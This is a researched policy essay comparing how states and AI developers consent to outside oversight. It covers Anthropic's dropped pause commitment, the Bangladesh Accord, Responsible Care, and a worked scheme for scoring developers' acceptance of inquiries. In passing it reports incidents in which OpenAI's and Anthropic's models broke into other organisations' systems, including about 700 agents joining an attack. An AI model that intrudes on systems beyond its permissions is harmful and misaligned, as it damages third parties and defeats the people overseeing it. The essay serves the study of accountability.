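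In 1999 the committee agreed to hear a complaint from Rawle Kennedy, a Trinidadian death-row prisoner, and treated the reservation as invalid. The decision was sound in principle, since a complaints procedure that excludes condemned prisoners denies them recourse when their lives are at stake. But Trinidad and Tobago responded the following March by giving notice that it was leaving altogether, and everyone else in the country lost the right to complain as well. Guyana also left and rejoined with a reservation in 1999, and it remains a party with that reservation in place.

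After Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago withdrew from one complaint procedure, people there could still petition the Inter-American Commission, which can hear cases against any member of the Organization of American States. Pauselli and Schoner use the two withdrawals as a test and find further evidence that complainants move between the systems when their options change.

These exits suggest that acceptance is not always an empty gesture, because a government has little reason to abandon a promise that places no burden on it. They are also rare, and Belarus is the only other country to have left the protocol for good. It gave notice in November 2022, after years of findings against it, and its exit took effect in February 2023.

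A withdrawal does not cancel complaints already filed. The Human Rights Committee therefore continued to decide cases against Belarus in 2023, as Cedar News' *Rising trend of violating freedom of expression and political rights* reports. In one, it upheld a complaint by Viktar Babaryka, whom the authorities had arrested in 2020 on his way to submit the signatures he needed to run for president.

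## How do firms differ from states in accepting oversight?

Firms can usually withdraw their consent to oversight more easily than states can. Belarus could not leave the UN's complaints procedure immediately, but when Anthropic in February 2026 dropped its promise to pause development under certain conditions, the change took effect the day the company announced it. However, legislatures and courts can compel firms to accept oversight, and firms in at least one industry have accepted stricter oversight than most governments would.

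### Contracts, memberships, signatures and policies

States consent to oversight by treaty. Every government that accepts complaints under the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights accepts the same text, apart from any reservations, and other governments can object if one tries to change the terms.

How a firm consents to oversight largely determines who can hold it to its commitments. The clothing brands that joined the Bangladesh Accord, a 2013 agreement on factory safety, signed a contract with trade unions that let the unions take a brand to arbitration. US chemical companies accepted Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes, as a condition of belonging to their trade association, which could expel them. AI developers join the EU Code by signing a form, and the European Commission asks for the signature of someone who can bind the company, such as a senior executive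 (*AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025).

A published policy is the weakest form of commitment, because nobody outside the company is a party to it. California's SB 53 can make a safety framework enforceable, but a company may put its legal duties in one document and its other promises in another. Anthropic, for example, has a Frontier Compliance Framework for what the law requires, while its separate Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. If a company breaks a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, it might not violate SB 53's duty to follow a published framework.

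### Who can compel them?

The UN's Human Rights Council can order an inquiry into a country without its consent, but the government can keep the investigators out. A legislature has far more power over a company that does business in its territory. The EU's AI Act, for example, binds even developers that have not signed any commitments.

A firm may accept outside scrutiny to keep a legislature from imposing something stricter, a motive that states rarely have. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a study of the chemical industry, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger write that firms that regulate themselves may hope for fewer inspections and weaker campaigns for new rules.

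Voluntary practice can also become a basis for law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that developers' safety frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that regulators find it much easier to require what developers already do. If he is right, even METR's narrow inquiry at OpenAI may have made a compulsory one easier to legislate, though it may also have led lawmakers to regard six days on site as normal.

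### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The commitment always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version, as Williams and Freund explain, let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

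Version 3.0 replaced the pause commitment with two lists. The first lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as maintaining its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. The second lists what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic recommends these measures but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

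Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model but lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs.

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is competition. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

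The thresholds had also been harder to apply than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but ambiguous results could not do that, especially when politicians were prioritizing growth and competitiveness. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need at higher levels. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, had concluded that nobody could yet achieve the strongest level of security they described.

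According to Karnofsky, Anthropic staff knew that declaring a model to be over one of the higher thresholds could force a pause and badly damage the company, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models fell short. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgements, but this pressure is a good argument for letting an outsider decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic instead removed the consequence, which makes it easier for staff to be candid but also means that an honest answer has less effect.

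Opinions of the changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy differ less than the headlines suggested. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but would rather it break them openly now than silently later. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive, mainly because the new version requires regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. They fear that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the extra transparency. They also report that some people have lost trust in Anthropic, which let the public believe the pause commitment was firmer than it was. Karnofsky accepts the company was responsible for that impression.

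A state that leaves a complaints procedure keeps its duties under the main treaty, because it cannot amend the treaty alone. Anthropic weakened its commitments on its own, so an outside compliance review would now test the company against the weaker text. The same revision also introduced outside review of risk reports in certain circumstances.

Developers could make such changes harder, as Meta did when it gave members of the Oversight Board a say in any reduction of the Board's powers. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect. It could promise three months' notice and let reviewers finish open cases under the old rules, as UN committees do. It could still adapt its policy to new evidence if it took both steps.

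### Secrets, lawsuits and speed

A government that accepts complaints gives up some sovereignty. Developers have more commercial worries.

Trade secrets limit what outsiders can publish more than what they can see. METR saw far more of OpenAI's records than it was allowed to quote. Anthropic proposes a narrower restriction for the formal reviews of its risk reports. Reviewers may not disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but may publish anything else, including criticism of how the company treated them. They must also judge whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable.

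Litigation is a bigger concern for a firm than for a state because an evaluator's finding could become evidence in a damages claim, whereas a UN committee's finding does not legally bind a government. Anthropic told prospective investors that people could sue it over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In its lawsuit, California has already used OpenAI's own disclosures.

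When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it stressed how fast its competitors were moving, but that is a much weaker reason to refuse an inquiry. A pause stops the work that keeps a developer at the front, while an inquiry takes up some employees' time and exposes some information but lets development continue. A company that could not pause unless its competitors did may still be able to let investigators in on its own.

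### What acceptance brings

Some repressive governments seem to accept UN complaints to please trading partners, and developers can hope for rewards too. The European Commission offers signatories of the EU Code simpler compliance, more predictable enforcement and less paperwork. Business customers may prefer a cautious supplier. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that these customers want models they can easily control and understand. Investors also have a stake. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and financial results.

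Most of these incentives reward developers for safe products or a good reputation. None requires a developer to let an outsider investigate a suspected breach, so a company can benefit from them and still refuse an inquiry. Large customers could change that by putting an inquiry clause in their contracts.

### Who chooses the overseer?

The governments that belong to a UN treaty elect its committee, generally for four-year terms. They may elect lenient members, but no single government can dismiss a member whose findings it dislikes. METR, by contrast, needs each developer's permission to keep working at that company.

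Anthropic's policy is meant to exclude reviewers who have a motive to please the company. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers cannot have family or romantic ties to Anthropic staff or live with them. But the policy's only example of financial dependence is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a consultancy that earned half its income from AI developers might still qualify.

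### The Bangladesh Accord

Clothing brands have accepted an overseer that none of them could dismiss alone. On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within about three weeks, H&M, Marks & Spencer, Tesco and other retailers had signed the Accord, according to Alford's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* (2013). By July, 70 companies had joined and agreed with the unions to have factories inspected within nine months. The five-year agreement covered every factory in Bangladesh that produced for them (Claims Journal, 2013).

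The disaster brought in companies that earlier negotiations had not. Gap had helped to write a memorandum on factory safety but refused to sign it, and announced in October 2012 that it would continue to regulate itself, according to the legal education site iPleaders. Some companies signed, but the organisers were still looking for more in the months before the collapse. Afterwards, activists and reporters found well-known labels in the rubble, so unions and campaigners could put pressure on brands by name. Gap and Walmart still stayed out and set up a separate programme, which gave unions no comparable power to enforce the brands' promises.

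Pogust Goodhead (2021), a law firm, describes how the Accord handles a dispute between a brand and a union:

1. A member of the Accord's staff investigates and presents the facts with a recommendation.
2. The Steering Committee, on which brands and unions have equal numbers of seats, makes a first decision.
3. The parties can try mediation.
4. If either side appeals against the committee's decision, the case goes to arbitration, and the result is final and binding.

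Alford welcomed the promise of arbitration but criticised the drafting of the clause. The clause nevertheless held up when it was first tested. Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought complaints against two fashion brands, and a tribunal in The Hague unanimously allowed both to proceed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord’s binding arbitration process scores legal win*. Both brands then settled, one for $2.3 million, most of it to make factories safer, so the tribunal never ruled on whether they had broken the agreement. But the threat of arbitration was credible enough for lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills to warn brands about the "potentially far-reaching impact" of signing the next version, as The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord* reports.

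The brands that signed the Bangladesh Accord agreed to inspections in advance and gave unions a route to an award that national courts could enforce. Few governments have accepted as much from a UN committee. But the brands consented only for a limited time and have had to renew the arrangement. According to the International Accord, the current programme in Bangladesh operates under a 2023 agreement and keeps the inspections, repairs and safety complaints procedure.

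An AI developer would have to open its own offices and records, including some that would be useful to its competitors. The inspectors, by contrast, entered buildings that mostly belonged to the brands' suppliers, and structural defects such as cracked columns are not trade secrets.

### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry also acted after a disaster, but it kept enforcement to itself. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care code and required every member to adopt it. Nash, who studied such codes across several industries, observes that trade associations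 impose them only where the public thinks an industry is unsafe or untrustworthy.

The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. Under the codes, companies were to reduce pollution continually, for example, but each could choose by how much. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to check. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had expelled none by the time of the first major study. Antitrust law was part of the reason, since it often restricts how far competitors can punish one another. An association of AI developers could face the same problem.

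King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether informal pressure was enough. It followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. It weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. It estimated how much a plant of a given size would emit in each sub-industry and year, and scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

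Members tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than other firms, and dirtier than others in their sub-industries. They also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but this finding is less certain. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm or plant with itself over time, partly because few firms joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not made members improve faster. Total toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise its progress without having done better than firms outside the programme.

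According to King and Lenox, membership worked as a smoke screen because careful and careless companies could display the same badge, and outsiders could not easily tell them apart. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) groups the dangers into adverse selection (poor performers join to hide among the rest), moral hazard (members neglect what nobody checks) and free riding. Georgia-Pacific, a member company, still considered the programme effective, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

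Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later addressed the biggest weakness in the first study, that companies choose whether to join the programme. If struggling firms join to get help, a simple comparison of members with non-members makes the programme look worse than it is. They therefore predicted whether a firm would join from the circumstances of its other plants. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, for instance, might make Dow more likely to join but should not directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana. The method works only if cleaner technology does not spread easily between a firm's plants, which they tested statistically.

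The study covered 2,735 plants and 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001 and found no average reduction in pollution intensity (pollution per employee) from membership in the programme. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution intensity by 7–9%, enough to cancel about a year of the average plant's improvement. A small group of plants improved because of the programme, but a much larger group got worse.

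Neither study covers Responsible Care after 2002, when outside certification began. Both measured routine pollution because serious accidents are too rare to compare in this way. The studies are therefore better evidence about whether companies follow a code that nobody checks than about whether such a code prevents disasters like Bhopal. AI safety frameworks mostly concern disasters of that kind.

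US nuclear operators had more success with self-regulation than the chemical industry, according to research that King and Lenox discuss. Their industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspected its members and twice gave its own assessments to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The nuclear industry was also smaller and less competitive. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate a company and penalize it.

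### Which of these conditions do AI developers face?

| | Bangladesh Accord | Responsible Care before 2002 | AI developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks compliance? | Inspectors under a joint agreement with unions | The companies themselves | The companies, evaluators they invite, and regulators where the law applies |
| Who can enforce the promise? | The unions that signed it | The trade association | The European Commission or California's Attorney General, for legal duties |
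| Who settles a dispute? | Arbitrators, if either side appeals | The trade association | The company, unless a case reaches a regulator or court |
| Do competitors accept the same terms? | Yes, among signatories | Yes, among members | Only where a law or shared code applies |

The Accord became binding because the brands made their promises to another party, which could take complaints about them to someone independent of both sides. The nuclear programme relied on a regulator. Responsible Care had neither such a party nor a regulator, and joining it did not make companies cleaner.

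AI developers, like nuclear operators, are increasingly subject to public regulators. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act give public authorities power over part of what developers promise, although no court has yet decided how strictly a safety framework binds the developer that wrote it. Both industries have few firms, but AI developers compete far harder, so each has more to lose by accepting terms that the others refuse.

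AI developers face only some of the pressure that produced the Accord. The attack on Hugging Face led to a lawsuit and letters from attorneys general, but it killed nobody. But developers share a reputation, as chemical companies did after Bhopal. Anthropic's prospectus warns that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This shared risk gives the most exposed companies a reason to want binding rules for everyone, but also gives the industry a reason to create a programme that improves its image and changes little else.

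A group of developers could copy the Accord without another law. They could all sign the same contract with an outside body, agree in advance to an inquiry after every incident of a defined kind, and let arbitrators settle disputes over access and redactions. Secrecy need not prevent this, since arbitrators can hear evidence in private, and the two fashion brands in the Hague cases never had to reveal their names. Finding an outside body to sign the contract would be harder. The unions had members inside the factories and did not need a brand's goodwill to keep operating, whereas an evaluator that took a developer to arbitration might never be invited to do another evaluation.

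## How can acceptance be measured?

Anyone who scores developers needs to assess separately whether a developer has agreed to an outside procedure, whether the procedure is any good, and how the developer behaves. A developer can agree to a useless procedure, or may behave well without having agreed to any.

The three can differ within one company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, gives Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable scores for quality, but adds that Meta undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An average of the policy's quality and the company's conduct would be of little use to an employee deciding whether to speak up.

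### Structural, process and outcome indicators

The UN human rights office, OHCHR, makes a similar separation when it measures states. OHCHR's *Human Rights Indicators* (2012) sorts indicators into three kinds, which its example of torture illustrates:

- Structural indicators record what a state has accepted or set up, such as the date when a code of conduct for police interrogations came into force.
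- Process indicators measure what the state does to keep its commitments, such as the share of prison and police staff whom it formally investigates for abuse.
- Outcome indicators measure the results for people, such as the number of reported cases of torture.

OHCHR wants each process indicator to connect a commitment with a result. For an AI developer, the structural indicator might be whether it has committed to an outside inquiry after every serious incident. The process indicators could be the share of incidents that outsiders investigated and how long they waited for transcripts, and the outcome indicator would be whether similar incidents recurred. The outcome indicator needs careful interpretation, because a developer that searches its records more thoroughly will find more incidents, as Anthropic did.

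Consent belongs among the structural indicators. The simplest measure of it for a state is a fraction:

acceptance rate = optional procedures accepted ÷ optional procedures available

Acceptance can be measured as the share of the eight UN complaint procedures in operation that a state has accepted. A state that has accepted four scores 50%. This measure is a narrower version of an OHCHR indicator, the proportion of listed human rights instruments that a state has ratified. Each acceptance is a public, dated legal act, so two people who count carefully should get the same number.

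People who measure acceptance as the share of available complaint procedures that a state has accepted still have to agree on what "available" means. A state that has joined only two of eight treaties, and accepts complaints under both, scores 2/2 if the count covers only the treaties it has joined and 2/8 if it covers all eight. Opt-out inquiry procedures need a separate count, because a state accepts them unless it opts out when it joins the treaty.

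OHCHR also warns against using its indicators to rank states. They are mainly meant to track one country over time, partly because every state must meet human rights standards, however badly others perform. The warning applies to companies too, since a developer could rank first among its rivals and still accept almost no outside scrutiny.

Developers have no public register of acceptances like the UN's, and there is no agreed list of procedures they should accept. Anyone calculating the share of procedures that developers have accepted first has to decide which procedures to count.

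### Judging the quality of a procedure

The most widely used test of quality is Principle 31 of the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which sets out eight criteria for procedures outside the courts, whether they rely on mediation or adjudication. Shift's *Piloting principles for effective company stakeholders grievance mechanisms* (2011) traces the criteria to a study of five pilot projects. OHCHR (2021) describes them as a benchmark for designing, assessing and revising such procedures.

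| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | The people it serves trust it, and someone is accountable for running it fairly |
| Accessible | Those people know about it and can get help if something prevents them from using it |
| Predictable | The stages, rough time limits and possible outcomes are clear in advance |
| Equitable | Complainants can get the information, advice and expertise they need to take part on fair terms |
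| Transparent | The parties hear how a case is going, and the public can learn how well the procedure works |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes and remedies are consistent with international human rights |
| A source of continuous learning | Those who run it use past cases to improve it and prevent further harm |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | A company that runs its own procedure consults the intended users and tries to settle cases through dialogue |

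The EU Code's copyright channel falls short on predictability, equity and transparency. Meta's Oversight Board at least has time limits and publishes its reasons.

The criteria are less helpful for judging results. They require remedies to respect human rights but set no other standard for what a successful complainant should receive, so a company could run a polite, prompt procedure that changes nothing. They also depend on somebody having a grievance, whereas a skipped safety test may have no identifiable victim. And because Principle 31 concerns grievances, it doesn't cover which records investigators may see or whether the company may redact their report, both of which determine the value of an inquiry. A good assessment would use the eight criteria for complaints and add those two points for inquiries.

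### What existing company scores capture

Several groups already score AI developers on their commitments. Three of these assessments cover some outside scrutiny, but none mainly measures whether developers consent to it.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues from the 2025 AAAI/ACM conference on AI ethics, scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments on whether they had kept them. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two coders separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%.

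A few of the indicators gave companies points for involving outsiders, through external red-teaming, bounties and sharing non-public information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared such information, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The average score for the commitment on bounties was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. But because the White House text has no procedure for complaints or inquiries, a company could score 100% without consenting to either.

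The Future of Life Institute's index is broader, with seven experts grading companies in six areas using 37 indicators. Three of the indicators cover whether a company has published its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. These three and an indicator on company structure make up the governance grade. The experts grade each area as a whole and choose their own weights, so the index has no separate grade for whistleblowing.

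Some of the evidence on whistleblowing comes from the companies themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Google DeepMind gave the strongest available answer on deadlines, saying it acknowledges a report within 7 days, gives an update within 30 and an outcome within 90, and lets the employee go to a regulator if it misses a deadline. The institute also recorded that the company had no public whistleblowing policy, so outsiders could not check that answer against the policy text.

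Another survey question listed who could receive reports, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind selected "External/independent third party", according to the Future of Life Institute. Both a contractor that runs a hotline and forwards the messages and a body with power to investigate would fit that description, so the answer is weak evidence of consent to an outside inquiry. Other indicators in the index record whether a company has signed the EU Code and the Seoul commitments, but a developer can sign the Seoul text without accepting any inquiry.

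In the third assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI judged 12 safety frameworks themselves against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion on a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use.

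G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, scored highest on the criterion for external audits, with 90%, because it promises a yearly external audit of its compliance. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. All 12 companies scored zero on the criterion of promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

Neither criterion affects the total much, since external audits account for 2.5% of the overall score and non-interference for about 0.2%. A developer that promised never to suppress an outside evaluator's report would therefore gain less than 0.2 percentage points. All the criteria that mainly concern third parties, including these two, make up only about a tenth of the total. These weights are reasonable for an assessment of risk management as a whole, but they make the total a poor guide to outside scrutiny.

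| | Wang and colleagues: White House commitments | Future of Life Institute: governance grade, 2026 | Stelling and colleagues: safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | B | 34% |
| Google | 76.7% | C- | 20% |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ | 21% |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | 16% |

Google and Meta swap places in the last column. Stelling and colleagues explain that they counted only the commitments in the frameworks, and that Meta's framework was more explicit on some points. Other assessments, they note, also credit published research and reports on individual models. They cite another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

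### A worked example

A measure of consent would start from the procedures. The scheme below is an illustration, not an established index. It covers six procedures and gives each a code from 0 to 3:

- 0: the developer has accepted nothing.
- 1: it has given one-off consent.
- 2: it has given standing consent, but the company decides whether a case goes ahead or how it ends.
- 3: it has given standing consent, and someone independent decides.

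The highest possible total is 18. Suppose firm A has agreed to four one-off outside reviews, each negotiated separately, while firm B has accepted only one procedure, an independent panel that rules on users' complaints.

| Procedure | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry into an incident | 1 | 0 |
| Compliance review | 1 | 0 |
| Outside review of risk assessments | 1 | 0 |
| Rights holders' complaints | 0 | 0 |
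| Users' complaints | 0 | 3 |
| Employees' concerns taken to an independent body | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 of 18 (22%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |
| Procedures with an independent decider | 0 | 1 |

Firm A has the higher total and firm B has more independent procedures, so which firm has accepted more depends on what the reader wants to know. Firm A has opened more of its work to outsiders, but it has no obligation to allow another review after the four end. Although firm B has opened much less, a user with a complaint next year can take it to someone the firm does not control.

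### Five developers

A procedure counts under this scheme only if at least one of the people who complain, investigate or decide comes from outside the company, so an internal hotline for employees does not count. Legally required procedures do not count as consent, and neither do tests that examine only a model. A company gets 0 if it has declined a procedure or if the evidence shows that its rules omit the procedure. A question mark means the public evidence considered here is inconclusive.

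| Procedure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry into an incident | 1 | 1 | ? | ? | ? |
| Compliance review | ? | 2 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| Outside review of risk assessments | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | ? |
| Rights holders' complaints | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Users' complaints about models | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Employees' concerns taken to an independent body | 0 | 1 | ? | ? | 0 |
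| Total of known codes | 4 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest total if every unknown were a 2 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 8 |

The codes for incidents are based on METR's inquiry at OpenAI and METR's agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic gets 2 for compliance because it promised a yearly review. Google and Meta get 0 because in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to set up independent audits. OpenAI has since promised to bring in evaluators but has not made the terms clear. xAI has updated its framework since Stelling and colleagues found no independent audit in it.

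The codes for risk reviews come mostly from METR's pilot with four companies. Anthropic gets a 2 because its policy requires an outside review in some circumstances and it has promised METR continuing access, though it could still end that access. Companies that signed the EU Code's copyright chapter get a 2 for rights holders' complaints. For employees, Anthropic's agreement on its four incidents lets staff share confidential information with METR, while OpenAI, in its policy, and xAI, in its survey answers, protect only reports to public authorities.

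No developer is known to let an independent body decide complaints about its models, and a company with any independent procedure would have good reason to advertise it. The last row therefore counts each unknown code as at most 2. On that assumption, Anthropic's lead is fairly secure, because its known codes already add up to 8 and only Google could score higher. The order of the other four is very uncertain. xAI's zero comes from two known codes and four unknown ones, so it mainly reflects how little the company has disclosed.

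The table contains no 3s. Meta would have one if the scheme covered social media posts, because users can appeal to the Oversight Board. Its known total would then rise from 1 to 4, equal to OpenAI's, and it would be the only one of the five companies with an independent procedure. Counting the Board would be misleading because the table is about AI models, over which the Board has no power, but a company that wanted a higher score would argue for including it.

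One-off consent also depends on having an incident to investigate. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a point for incident inquiries because their models broke into other organisations' systems. A developer with no serious incidents has had nothing to consent to and should not score worse for that. Standing consent avoids this problem because a company can promise to accept an inquiry before anything has gone wrong.

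### Which weights are fair?

The codes 0 to 3 rank procedures, but adding them up assumes that one independent procedure is worth exactly three one-off reviews. Nothing in the evidence supports that ratio. Firm A scores higher than firm B whenever four one-off reviews are worth more than one independent procedure. If the highest code were 5 instead of 3, firm B would score higher, by five points to four.

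In the real table, OpenAI gets 2 points for a copyright complaint form that may never have helped anyone, and 1 point for an inquiry that showed how about 700 of its agents joined an attack. The codes are right about the form of consent, since the copyright channel is permanent and the inquiry was not, but they are a bad guide to how much the public learned.

Changing the weights would move the problem elsewhere. It would be better to publish each developer's full row of codes and the number of procedures at each level, and to treat the total as a rough aid at most. Readers who care most about incidents could then look at the code for incidents alone.

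Comparisons over time are difficult too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered eight companies. The next edition added a ninth company and two indicators, one of them on military use. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the two editions, and a reader cannot easily tell how much of the fall came from changes at the company and how much from the new indicators.

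### Withdrawal and secret agreements

Because a developer may be able to withdraw its consent suddenly, a score for consent needs a date. It should also record how much notice the developer must give and whether open cases would continue after withdrawal. Credit for one-off consent should expire, perhaps a year after the review, so that a company can't keep a good score for long because of a single decision.

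AI developers have weakened some of their commitments. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment was the most visible case, but the institute's 2026 index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the expert panel called this "moving the goalposts".

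Smaller edits are easier to miss. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. The version it published that August replaced this commitment with a statement that xAI "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues lowered several of xAI's scores because of the change. They noticed it only because they compared the two texts line by line, and they recommend that companies publish a log of changes with reasons.

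Secret agreements create the opposite error, because a company may have accepted more than the public can see. Any participant that quietly left METR's pilot would be an example. Wang and colleagues gave a company 0 whenever they found no public evidence, which rewards openness but treats a careful company that keeps quiet the same as a careless one. They acknowledge that the companies had never promised to publish such evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting.

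A question mark is fairer for a past review, which may have taken place in private. But standing consent is valuable mainly because outsiders can rely on it. Outsiders who don't know that a developer has promised an inquiry after every serious incident won't notice when it fails to hold one. A developer can announce that an agreement exists while keeping the details confidential, and it should get no credit for standing consent until it has done so.

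### Procedures that nobody uses

A procedure may go unused because nobody has a grievance, because nobody knows about it, or because the people who know about it do not trust it. The code for acceptance would be the same in each case. OHCHR's process indicators help, especially the number of complaints received and the proportion redressed. For developers, it would be useful to know how many cases outsiders brought, how many the company rejected as inadmissible, how long the rest took and what changed afterwards.

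Those figures should be reported alongside the code for consent but should not change it. Deducting points when few people complain would give a developer a reason to encourage trivial complaints, and deducting them when many do would give it a reason to make complaining harder.

### Disagreement between coders

Even yes-or-no questions leave a lot of room for judgement. The two coders in the White House study agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%, before discussion. Wang and colleagues call this level of agreement substantial. But slightly more than half of the final answers were yes, and two people who answered at random in that proportion would agree about half the time. On that assumption, the coders' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Much of the disagreement came from vague commitments, such as the promise to work on "protecting children".

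Coders would probably disagree more on a four-level scale. One might give Anthropic a 3 for risk reviews because it cannot veto METR's findings, while another might give it a 2 because it chose METR and can end METR's access. A coder might also give OpenAI a point for employees because METR interviewed nine of its researchers. Anthropic's single agreement on its four incidents earns points in two rows of the table, but a stricter coder would count it in only one.

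The remedy is to have at least two people code every cell separately and to publish the quotation and reasoning behind each code. Stelling and colleagues did much of this, publishing more than 100,000 words of explanation for 780 scores. Their text and appendix still disagree in places. OpenAI's score for external audits, for instance, is 50% in one and 75% in the other. Because they published the scores and the reasons for them, readers can find such errors and judge whether they matter.

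### How companies could game the score

Once a score affects a developer's reputation, the easiest way to raise it is to accept procedures that will never cause trouble. A developer could create an independent panel for complaints about a minor product, or define a "serious incident" so narrowly that none ever qualifies. Either would earn a 3. The same problem arose unintentionally in the White House study, where 14 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models of that kind.

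Ambitious promises are also easier to make for companies that face little pressure to carry them out. On 24 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI has the best score. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could learn from the others, but also that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to publish strong commitments because fewer people will hold them to those commitments.

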